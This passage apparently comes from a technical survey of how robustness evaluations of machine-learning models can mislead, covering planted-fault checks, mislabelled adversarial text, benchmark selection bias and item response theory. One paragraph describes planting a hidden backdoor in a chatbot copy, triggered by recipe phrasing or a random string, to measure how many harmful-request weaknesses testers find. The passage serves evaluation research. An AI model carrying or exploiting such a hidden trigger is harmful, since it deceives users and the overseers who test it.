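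Two of the three are forms of surprise coverage, which is based on how much the network's response to each input differs from its responses to the training data. The distance-based form measures how far the activations (the neurons' outputs) in the last hidden layer are from those of the nearest training example. The likelihood-based form estimates how probable such activations are, given the training data. Both divide the range of surprise values into 1,000 buckets and report the share of buckets that contain at least one test input.

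Input distribution coverage uses a separate network, trained on the same pictures as the tested network, to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. Coverage depends on how many combinations of values in these lists the test set reaches, and calculating it doesn't involve the tested network.

The table compares predicted and actual detection rates on random subsets of the real test sets. $R^2$ measures how closely the two follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. A slope of 1 means the predictions are neither too high nor too low overall.

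| Adequacy metric | Lowest $R^2$ | Average distance of slope from 1 | Average prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.79 | 2.56 | Not compared |

Mutation score predicted the detection rate best, with a typical error of 9 percentage points, but it took about five times as long to run as distance-based surprise coverage and eight times as long as input distribution coverage. Likelihood-based surprise coverage was unusable in some cases. For two networks, the actual detection rate was about eight times the predicted rate.

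### Why raw scores do not compare across models

The curves differed greatly between networks. On the training subsets, a mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a detection rate of 0.2 for VGG16, a network trained on photographs of house numbers, and 0.8 for LeNet-4, trained on pictures of clothing. That is roughly 118 of VGG16's 590 estimated faults and 410 of LeNet-4's 512. Requiring a score of at least 0.8 would therefore allow a test set that misses four-fifths of VGG16's estimated faults.

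A mutation score measures how hard a network's mutants are to kill, which may differ from how hard its faults are to find. For most networks, the first mutants were much easier to kill than faults were to detect, so the score rose quickly while the detection rate was still low. *TEASMA* attributes the variation between networks to their architectures and training data, which affect what kinds of mutants the tool can make.

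Surprise coverage has the same problem. Subsets that detected nearly every fault covered less than 40% of the distance-based buckets for two networks and close to all of them for the ImageNet network. To compare test sets across models, an evaluator has to compare the predicted detection rates and build a new curve whenever the model changes.

Much of the accuracy of even the predicted rates may come from the number of pictures in each set, because adding pictures can raise both the score and the number of faults found. On the training subsets, the rank correlation with the detection rate was at least 0.98 for all four metrics, including input distribution coverage, which ignores the network. The average share of mutants killed per picture, which does not grow with set size, had a correlation below 0.1. Comparing sets of equal size, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did for neuron coverage,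 would show how much the metrics add to a count of pictures.

The results also concern accuracy on unaltered pictures, not robustness to hostile changes. The method assumes that training and test pictures come from similar distributions. An attack produces pictures unlike those in the training set, so a robustness evaluation would need its own calibration on attacked pictures. When *TEASMA* checks its predictions, it counts only the faults that at least one picture in the full test set reveals, so a fault that the full set misses doesn't lower the score.

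### Planting a failure for an attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, use planted faults to check attacks. Their binarization test modifies a defended network so that every picture in the check has at least one harmful change within the allowed limit. An adequate attack should then succeed on all of them. For each picture $x$ and limit $\varepsilon$, the evaluator does the following:

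1. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Together these layers form a function $f^*$ that turns a picture into a list of features.
2. Make many randomly altered versions of $x$ that lie inside the limit, usually 999, and one version that lies exactly on it.
3. Train a new last layer $g$ to put $x$ and the inner versions in class 0 and the version on the limit in class 1. If $g$ cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
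4. Run the original attack on the new network $h=g\circ f^*$, starting from $x$, and record whether it finds an allowed change that produces class 1.
5. Run a random search with about as many tries, to see how difficult the task is.

The version on the limit is itself a harmful change, so the true robust accuracy of $h$ on these pictures is zero. With correct scoring there are no false failures either, and the identity for observed robust accuracy reduces to

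$$\hat R_n(h)=\frac{m}{n}.$$

The robust accuracy measured for $h$ under the attack is therefore the share of failures that the attack missed. The evaluator can almost never get this number for the original network.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a pass mark of 95%. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of the two, the developers' attack found the planted failure in only 4% of cases because a mistake in the evaluation code let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

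The other newly broken defence uses a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. For such defences, the planted picture must also pass the detector without being flagged. An attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass this test if the detector rarely flags pictures in the modified task, so a second, inverted test requires the attack to find a picture that the detector flags. The developers' attack scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the second. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

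### Passing and failing the check

For two of the thirteen defences, the attack passed the binarization test even though the evaluation was bad. In one evaluation, the attack was designed to move pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. If the network had already misclassified a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The modified network always classifies the unaltered picture correctly, so the test could not reveal this flaw in the attack. For the other defence, random search found the planted failure in more than 75% of cases, so the task was too easy to separate weak attacks from strong ones.

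An evaluator can make the task harder by adding more inner versions or by moving the boundary between the classes closer to the planted picture. Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary for a defence on which three attacks had given robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the task became harder, the two weaker attacks missed more of the planted failures, while the strongest, FAB, still found all of them. But FAB found nothing on one of the networks in Croce and Hein's evaluation, so an attack that passes the check on one defence must be checked again on the next.

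If the task is too hard, even a good attack will fail. The researchers therefore advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the result with that of random search. An evaluator could make the task easy enough for almost any attack to pass, so how much the attack outperforms random search is more informative than whether it passes.

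An attack that fails the check can still be useful. The paper's abstract suggests that the stronger attacks used to re-evaluate the defences passed, but four of them also failed, even though they had substantially lowered the defences' robust accuracy. The failures an attack finds in a model are real whether or not the attack passes the check. A failed check weakens a claim that the model is robust, because it shows that the attack can miss failures in a very similar network.

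### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these methods is that a test that finds planted faults might still miss natural ones. For ordinary programs, there is good evidence against this objection. In their 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues cite research on Java projects in which the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults, and a study at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also found real bugs. This is plausible because programmers' mistakes are often small, such as one wrong comparison sign, and mutants contain the same kind of mistake.

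The comparison is harder for networks. *MuFF* (2025), which introduces a newer method for damaging trained networks, notes that such damage is difficult to connect to real faults because a person can't interpret a changed weight the way they can read a changed line of code. Retrained mutants are easier to interpret but simpler than many real faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, for example to the loss function or an activation function, while a real faulty program may need several corrections. Applying DeepCrime repeatedly might reproduce these combinations.

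One reply is that a mutant doesn't need to look like a fault if killing it predicts finding one. *TEASMA*'s calibration gives this some support, subject to the doubts about set size. It also shows that the prediction must come from a curve fitted to the particular network, because the raw score can be badly misleading.

Resemblance to programmers' mistakes may be the wrong standard for judging mutants in a robustness evaluation. A network can fail under tiny adversarial changes to its input even if its training code has no bug, so a mutant that copies a real coding error could still be a poor stand-in for an adversarial weakness. The binarization test is closer to the weaknesses a robustness evaluation is meant to find, because it plants a harmful input change within the allowed limit and keeps nearly all of the defended network. But it places the weakness in a newly trained last layer with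 only two classes, and the original network's failures may be harder for an attack to find.

For the thirteen defences, the check caught eleven of the thirteen flawed evaluations and passed nine of the thirteen stronger attacks. Every defence turned out to be breakable, so the results don't show how the check would perform on a robust one.

A chatbot developer could apply the same approach by secretly training a copy to answer one type of harmful request whenever it is written as a recipe, then counting how many testers discover this. Even excellent testers would probably miss the fault if the trigger were a random string of letters, and anyone would find it if the copy answered every harmful request. The check would be informative only if the planted weakness were about as hard to find as the chatbot's natural ones, and the developer would have to estimate that difficulty from weaknesses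 testers had already found.

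## Test items that are wrong, unnatural or unrepresentative

Planted faults help an evaluator find out how many failures a test misses. A test can also count failures caused by a faulty item rather than by the model, or give correct results on items that have little to do with the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a classifier recognises road signs in bad weather, and tests it on photographs with added fog. If the fog is so thick that no driver could read a stop sign, "stop" is no longer a fair answer to expect. If a bug in the fog program paints purple stripes across the picture, the sign is still a stop sign, but no weather produces purple stripes. And if the set has fifteen densities of fog but no snow or glare, it is weak evidence about bad weather in general, even if every picture is realistic and correctly labelled.

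The first two problems create false failures, and these weaken the bound that an attack puts on robustness. Without them, true robust accuracy can't exceed the score under attack. With $w$ false failures among $n$ items, the identity for observed robust accuracy gives only

$$R_n(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+\frac{w}{n}.$$

An evaluator can estimate $w$ by having people check a random sample of the recorded failures. Suppose an attack breaks a model on 400 of 1,000 items, and people check 100 of the 400 and find that 20 are false failures. Then about 80 of the 400 are probably false, and the upper bound rises from 60% to about 68%. Because the sample is small, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 110, which puts the bound between 65% and 71%.

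### Altered sentences and their labels

Limiting how much an attack can change an image's pixels helps keep the image's label correct. Text has no equivalent limit, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark for language models, and measured how often the altered text no longer fit its label. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions have the same meaning. Some methods swap words for synonyms or typos, and others rephrase the sentence or add distracting text.

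Most of these attacks need a model to search against, so the researchers used three stand-in models based on BERT and RoBERTa. They kept a sentence altered to attack one stand-in only if the other two also misclassified it. They then dropped sentences in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people labelled each remaining sentence, and it entered the benchmark if at least four chose its original label.

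About 90% of the successful attacks failed this process. Automatic filters accounted for most of the rejections in the paper's detailed figures for the five word-level attacks, although its abstract attributes the failures to sentences whose meaning had changed or that misled the annotators. The last column below is calculated from the detailed figures.

| Task | Did not fool all stand-ins | Too many words changed | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people checked |
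|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Entailment or contradiction (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

A sentence that BERT gets wrong and RoBERTa gets right may be a genuine failure of BERT, so the first column is not evidence about meaning. The finding that annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the sentences they saw, even though few words had changed, is better supported. Most rejections happened because the annotators disagreed with each other, rather than because they agreed on a new label.

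This filtering greatly lowers attack success rates. TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms, fooled the stand-ins on 95.4% of film reviews, but the rate after all the filtering was 9.0%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the attack exposes a real failure, since the first includes false failures and the second leaves out genuine ones that didn't transfer. People kept 37% of the TextFooler reviews they checked, and if that share held for all its successes, the rate would be about 35%. This is a rough guess because the reviews they checked had already been filtered. The transfer filter probably raised the share of bad sentences, since a sentence whose meaning really has changed should "fool" every competent model, while the limit on changed words lowered it.

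The annotators' agreement before the final selection supports the view that many altered sentences were ambiguous. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning that everyone agrees. Qualified annotators reached 0.60 to 0.74 on unaltered sentences, depending on the task, but only 0.11 to 0.38 on altered ones. Their majority vote matched the original labels on just 85% to 95% of the unaltered examples, so those labels were imperfect too, and some of the rejections may be due to the source data rather than the attack.

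Wang and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority label on 85% to 92% of the final items. This is weak evidence of the items' quality, because each item was included only if at least four of its five annotators agreed, and the figure would be around 80% or more for any set selected that way.

Human checking reduces false failures but doesn't eliminate them. The task in one AdvGLUE item is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The attack changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life" in one question, but the expected answer is still that they are duplicates, which a reader could reasonably dispute. About 35% of the test items never went through the human check because the researchers considered the distracting additions and the examples written by people already valid.

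Wrong labels don't affect all models equally. Suppose an attack turns a positive review into a negative one and the benchmark keeps the old label. A model that correctly predicts "negative" is marked wrong, while a model that ignores the changed word and still predicts "positive" is marked right. The benchmark can therefore score the more accurate model as less robust.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, has the same fault. It gives a model 500 problems from real software projects and runs tests on the code the model writes. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified measures capability, not robustness, but a correct program that fails a flawed test is the same kind of false failure.

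The 59.4% is the rate among the 138 often-failed problems examined, not the whole benchmark. Flawed tests make models fail, so often-failed problems will contain more flaws than problems chosen at random. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16.4% of the 500, and that would be the overall rate only if the other 362 had no flaws. Models had not necessarily solved all 82, since a wrong program also fails a flawed test. Often-failed problems are still a sensible place to look first, because false failures are more common there.

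### How visible a change is

For pictures, evaluators often use visibility as a cheap substitute for asking people about labels. If nobody can see the change, the right answer should be the same. Guo and colleagues include three such metrics in their framework. Average distortion compares the size of the change with the size of the picture's own pixel values:

$$\mathrm{ALD}_p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}-x^{(i)}\rVert_p}{\lVert x^{(i)}\rVert_p}.$$

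Here $x^{(i)}$ is an original picture, $x^{(i)}_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered version, and $m$ is the number of successful attacks. The value of $p$ determines how to combine the pixel values. For example, an attack might raise one pixel by 8 in a picture with four pixels, each with the value 100. With $p=2$, which squares the values, adds them and takes the square root, the change has size 8 and the picture has size 200, so the distortion is 4%. Raising all four pixels by 8 doubles the distortion to 8%. With $p=\infty$, which uses only the largest value, the distortion is 8% in both cases.

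Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. Perturbation sensitivity distance divides the change to each pixel by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels, then adds up the results. It does this because people notice a change more easily in a smooth area, such as clear sky, than in a textured one, such as long grass. A change of 4 adds 2 to the total if the surrounding standard deviation is 2, but only 0.2 if it is 20.

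All three metrics depend on the model because they count only successful attacks. They can also give conflicting results for the same pictures. The table gives their values for PGD on CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel, for the undefended network and the adversarially trained one (PAT).

| Metric | Undefended | PAT | Network with the more visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distortion | 5.4% | 6.1% | PAT |
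| Structural similarity | 95.2% | 96.1% | Undefended |
| Perturbation sensitivity distance | 59.1 | 153.8 | PAT |

PAT's pictures had changed less according to structural similarity but far more according to the sensitivity distance, so an evaluator who reported only one of these metrics would reach a different conclusion depending on which it was. Guo and colleagues write that attacks with a limit on each pixel are harder to see than those with a limit on the sum of the changes or the sum of their squares. Their CIFAR-10 results show the opposite on every metric. For the undefended network, average distortion was 5.4% with the per-pixel limit, against 0.7% and 1.9% with the other two. Such comparisons also depend on how large a change the evaluator allows under each kind of limit.

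Even a perfect measure of how visible a change is would only partly show whether the label is still correct. Heavy snow added to a photograph of a dog is obvious, but the label "dog" is still correct. In text, changing one word in twenty may be easy to overlook and still reverse the meaning, which is why so many bad sentences passed the 15% limit in AdvGLUE. Visibility matters more when the claim is about attackers who need to go unnoticed, because an obvious change is then outside the allowed set whether or not the label is still correct.

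Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with scores designed for pictures with a foreground and a background, so they left the handwritten digits out of that measurement. They also measured how evenly a model's predictions on a test set were spread over the possible labels, using an index that ecologists apply to the mix of species in a habitat. If the model labels nearly all of a set's altered pictures "frog", the set tests only a narrow range of the model's behaviour. However, the index depends on the model's predictions, so a low value could come from the pictures or from a model that labels every picture "frog".

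### The second ImageNet test set

A test can also mislead when most of its labels are correct and its images are natural. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-v2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original set. This looked like a serious weakness in the models, because new images collected the same way should make little difference.

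*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to how the new pictures were chosen. Both teams of collectors had shown candidate pictures to paid annotators and asked which ones contained, say, a goldfish. The share of annotators who pick a picture is its selection frequency, and models are more accurate on pictures where it is high. Recht and colleagues therefore matched the new set to the old one on selection frequency. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew 40% of the new ones from that range.

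About ten annotators give only a noisy estimate of a picture's true selection frequency. Suppose a pool of 1,000 new candidates contains 900 pictures with a true frequency of 0.5 and 100 with a true frequency of 0.9. On average, 40 of the weaker pictures and 19 of the clearer ones will get exactly eight votes out of ten. Now suppose that 1,000 pictures from the old set, which had already been filtered for quality, have the reverse proportions. About 4 of the weaker ones and 174 of the clearer ones will get eight votes. Matching on the estimate of 0.8 treats these new and old pictures as equal, but their true frequencies average 0.63 and 0.89.

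Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution for the original set and $p_{\text{pool}}$ the one for the new candidates, with shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then matching with $n$ annotators gives a new set with the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}.$$

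With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten annotators, the result is 71% like the old set and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 annotators, it is 91% like the old set, but no finite number of annotators removes the bias completely.

To measure the effect, they showed pictures from both sets to new annotators, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, which made the new set look slightly clearer. They couldn't have seen the problem in their own measurements, because they had used the same measurements to choose the pictures. Similarly, if somebody flips thousands of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins will all look two-headed until they are flipped again.

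The researchers then estimated how large the accuracy drop would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched.

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the new pictures by the 40 new readings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for the noise that remains (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points, ± 1.5 |

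So selection seems to account for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The last estimate depends on the form of the statistical model, although it changed little when they varied the model's flexibility. They also found the bias in the original data, without relying on their new annotators. When they used five of the original readings per picture instead of ten, which makes the matching noisier, the drop increased from 12 to 14 points.

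The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real effect of new data, from researchers having tuned their models to the old test set, or from more bias of the same kind. The statistical model doesn't account for some annotators being stricter than others. The old pictures also had to satisfy annotators twice, once when ImageNet was built and again during the replication, while the new ones had to satisfy them only once.

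The models still do worse on pictures that people find less clear, and some of those pictures may have the wrong label. But this is a weaker and less surprising claim than the first interpretation of the drop, which was that models fail when someone repeats the same collection with the same care.

### Corruptions that resemble the training data

ImageNet-C, the standard set of image corruptions, can make models look more robust than they are, unlike the new ImageNet pictures, which made them look more fragile. Developers often improve robustness by augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. They usually leave out the fifteen corruptions in the test, since training on those would make it pointless. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this precaution is not enough. For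 instance, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, and networks trained on such pictures did much better on motion blur without being trained on it.

To measure similarity, they describe each alteration by how it moves a picture's internal features in a trained network, averaged over a sample of pictures. Their distance between a training scheme and a corruption is

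$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme, $f(a)$ is the average movement that alteration $a$ causes, and the second term is the average movement for the corruption. They take the minimum, and not an average over the scheme, because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed two corruptions into the training data and tested on one of them, the error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

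They trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the test, networks trained on alterations more similar to the corruption tended to make fewer errors (the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6). Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second test from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 candidates, such as warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and chose ten that were far from the original fifteen but equally hard for a network with ordinary training. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any of the special training methods performed. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

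| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points, then 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points, then 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points, then 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian do equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, and its gains are mostly on corruptions that resemble noise. AugMix combines many kinds of alteration, so a new corruption is more likely to resemble one of them. Patch Gaussian does make a network more robust to noise, which matters to a buyer whose cameras produce noisy pictures, but the ImageNet-C score should not be taken as evidence about corruptions in general.

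Results from five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation count against the second test being harder in some general way that ordinary training doesn't reveal. Three of them did better on its dissimilar corruptions, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two did worse, by 0.1 and 1.1. But similarity can't explain everything, because a model trained on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings also did 3.4 points worse on the second test, although those pictures look like none of the corruptions in either test.

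The second test is not a representative sample either, because the researchers chose its corruptions for being unlike the first fifteen. They suggest treating corruptions as data, using some to develop a method and keeping dissimilar ones for the final test. ImageNet-C uses tens of thousands of pictures, so the sampling error from the pictures is tiny, but it has only fifteen types of corruption. The second test has only ten, and leaving out two of them would put AutoAugment at 57.3% and Patch Gaussian at 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

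## Separating the difficulty of a test from the robustness of a model

Mintun and colleagues used a network with ordinary training to match the difficulty of their two corruption tests. Most robustness tests have no measure of difficulty, so a score of 40% could come from a fragile model on easy items or a robust model on hard ones.

Making the test harder doesn't solve this problem. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) cites LIBERO-PRO, a test of robot-control models, in which models with over 90% accuracy under standard conditions fell to 0% when the conditions changed. This is strong evidence that the models are fragile, but models that all score 0% can't be ranked by fragility.

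### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions separately from the ability of the people who answer them. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a test taker passes an item is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability. If the test takers are classifiers and passing means withstanding an altered picture, $\theta$ measures robustness. The difficulty $b$ is the value of $\theta$ at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination $a$ determines how steeply that chance rises with $\theta$ around $b$.

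The table compares a model at $\theta=0$ with one at $\theta=1$ on four kinds of item. The last column shows roughly how many items of each kind an evaluator needs for the expected gap between the two models' scores to be twice its standard error.

| Item | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Chance of passing at θ = 1 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = −3 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 2,450 |
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 8 |
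| a = 2, b = 4 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 2,450 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 130 |

Both models almost always pass the items at $b=-3$ and almost always fail those at $b=4$, so the very hard items are as uninformative as the very easy ones. For a much more robust pair, at $\theta=3.5$ and $\theta=4.5$, the items at $b=4$ would separate the models better than any others in the table. How well an item separates models therefore depends on how robust the models are.

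To estimate these values, evaluators run many models on many items, record each pass or failure, and find the values of $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ that best explain the results. With 100 models and 1,000 items, there are 100,000 results and only 2,100 unknowns. In the earlier case, there were always more unknowns than scores because each pairing of model and test had its own number of missed failures. Here there are fewer unknowns because we assume that an item has the same difficulty for every model. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every $\theta$ and every $b$ changes none of the probabilities. A value of $\theta$ therefore has meaning only in relation to the other models and items on the scale.

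If evaluators know how difficult each item is, they can compare models that were tested on different items. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, notes that total scores suit tests in which everybody answers the same questions, but are sometimes unusable when people answer different ones. Suppose two models each pass half their items, but the first model's items have difficulty $b=0$ and the second's have $b=1$. Their accuracy is the same, but their estimated abilities are 0 and 1. If the first model's items have discrimination $a=2$, the second model should pass about 88% of them.

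### Grading questions and test sets

In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied such models to the results of 161 systems on the 11,873 development-set questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of questions and ranked the systems on each, both by estimated ability and by accuracy. The two ability rankings agreed more closely than the two accuracy rankings. The difference was modest overall and greatest for small samples.

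They also tried several ways of choosing a few questions to rank new systems with. With small samples, choosing the hardest questions worked worse than choosing at random, while choosing the most discriminating ones worked better. This is direct evidence that a harder test can be a worse one. Their version of the model allows $a$ to be negative. A negative $a$ means that weaker systems pass an item more often than stronger ones, which is often a sign of a faulty item.

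In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) evaluated whole test sets. They ran 18 language models on 29 English test sets, using five saved copies of each model from different stages of training, and put all the items on one scale. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so they added a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly.

To find out which tests could still detect progress, they calculated how steeply each item's curve rises at the ability of the best model. In the two-parameter model, this slope is

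$$\frac{dP}{d\theta}=a\,P(1-P).$$

If the best model is at $\theta=1$ and $a=2$ for both items, the slope is 0.39 for an item at $b=0.5$ but only 0.005 for one at $b=4$. A small improvement in the model would show on the first item but barely on the second.

Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most items with steep slopes. Only MC-TACO was also among the five with the most difficult items. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank had little room left to separate strong models. How far people outperformed models on a test was only a weak sign of how much room it had left. Across 22 test sets, the correlation between that gap and the slope was 0.21.

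The grades were fairly stable when Vania and colleagues left out the strongest models and refitted the scale. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.955. But they warn that they did not check whether each test measures the skill it is supposed to. Tests in which the model must pick out a passage of text had the highest discrimination, possibly just because they have many more wrong answers.

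### When one scale does not fit every model

The most important assumption is that a single number describes each model. *The Elements of Item Response Theory and its Framework* (2012), a study of what astronomy students misunderstand, calls this unidimensionality. It also cites a minimum of about 100 test takers for items marked right or wrong. Vania and colleagues had 90 sets of answers from only 18 models, so the sets were far from independent.

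Describing a model's robustness often takes more than one number. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues ran PGD with a limit on the sum of the pixel changes, and their PAT network kept 71.7% accuracy, against 68.0% for ALP. With a limit on each pixel, PAT kept 35.1% and ALP 39.8%. The attack may have missed different numbers of failures in the two networks, but the simplest explanation is that each network withstands one kind of change better. If so, which network is more robust depends on how many items with each kind of change the test contains.

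A single scale can hide differences in which corruptions a model withstands. Suppose a test has 80 items with noise and 20 with blur, and the models that withstand noise tend to fail on blur. The estimated $\theta$ will mostly measure resistance to noise, and the blur items may get a negative discrimination because models with a high $\theta$ fail them. If an evaluator removes these items as faulty, the remaining items will fit the scale better, but the test will no longer measure robustness to blur.

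Missed failures can also mislead the model. In the example of models F and G, Test 1 gave F a robust accuracy of 75% and G 70%, although G was truly more robust. If all the items in a test are equally difficult and $a=1$, the estimated difference in robustness is

$$\theta_F-\theta_G=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}-\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}\approx 0.25.$$

Test 2, with scores of 42% and 61%, gives a difference of −0.77. An evaluator with both tests would notice that no single difference fits the results. But with Test 1 alone, the statistical model fits perfectly and still ranks F first. It can correct for an attack that is weak against every tested model by treating the items as easier, but when an attack is especially weak against one tested model, it counts that model's extra passes as robustness.

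The model also assumes local independence, meaning that once $\theta$ is known, passing one item does not make passing another more likely. Ten noisy versions of the same photograph break this assumption, and treating them as ten separate pieces of evidence makes the estimate look more precise than it is. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) describes a procedure for checking for such problems. It first estimates how many separate abilities the items involve, then repeatedly removes items that depend on one another, fit the curve badly or hardly discriminate, until none remain.

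Studies of language models differ on whether extra scales help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a version with several skills predicted the systems' answers better than versions with one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) got better results from a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks than from either a version with several abilities or a single scale for all six. The extra flexibility may not have helped because they had only 102 models to fit, and every additional scale brings more values to estimate.

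*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, fits one scale to several unlike datasets. They include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Wordle Arena, a word game. The results suggest that GPQA may soon have no hard questions left for models, while Wordle Arena continues to provide hard cases. The prediction is sound only if science questions and word games measure the same ability, which the results of Hofmann and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

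### Dividing by a reference model

An evaluator without results from a hundred models can use simpler corrections. Mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C, uses one reference model to measure difficulty. For a model $f$ and a set $C$ of corruption types, each applied at several severities $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_s E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}},$$

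where $E$ is an error rate. The division puts each corruption on a scale relative to the reference model, so a reduction of 10 points counts for more where the reference makes few errors. In the invented example below, two models have the same average error but different mean corruption errors.

| | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Plain average | mCE with reference 1 | mCE with reference 2 |
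|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 80% | 40% | | | |
| Reference 2 | 40% | 60% | | | |
| Model M | 60% | 20% | 40% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Model N | 50% | 30% | 40% | 68.8% | 87.5% |

M does better with the first reference and N with the second. The correction therefore mixes the difficulty of each corruption with the particular weaknesses of the reference model. Guo and colleagues drop the division and report the plain average error, which doesn't depend on a reference model but doesn't adjust for difficulty either. They say that their measure differs from the original but keep the name, so their figures can't be compared with mean corruption errors from papers that do divide.

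Neither version separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. A model that is better at recognising objects will usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures too, even if corruption raises its error by just as much. Guo and colleagues therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts the error on unaltered pictures. The relative version can favour a model that makes more mistakes on corrupted pictures. If one model's error rises from 10% to 50% and another's from 30% to 60%, the second has the smaller increase but the higher final error.

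### Subtracting the accuracy one would expect

Effective robustness, from Taori and colleagues' 2020 study of natural distribution shifts, compares a model with others of similar ordinary accuracy. An evaluator first measures many ordinary models on the standard test set and on the shifted one, then fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. For a new model,

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{accuracy on the shifted set}-\beta(\text{accuracy on the standard set}).$$

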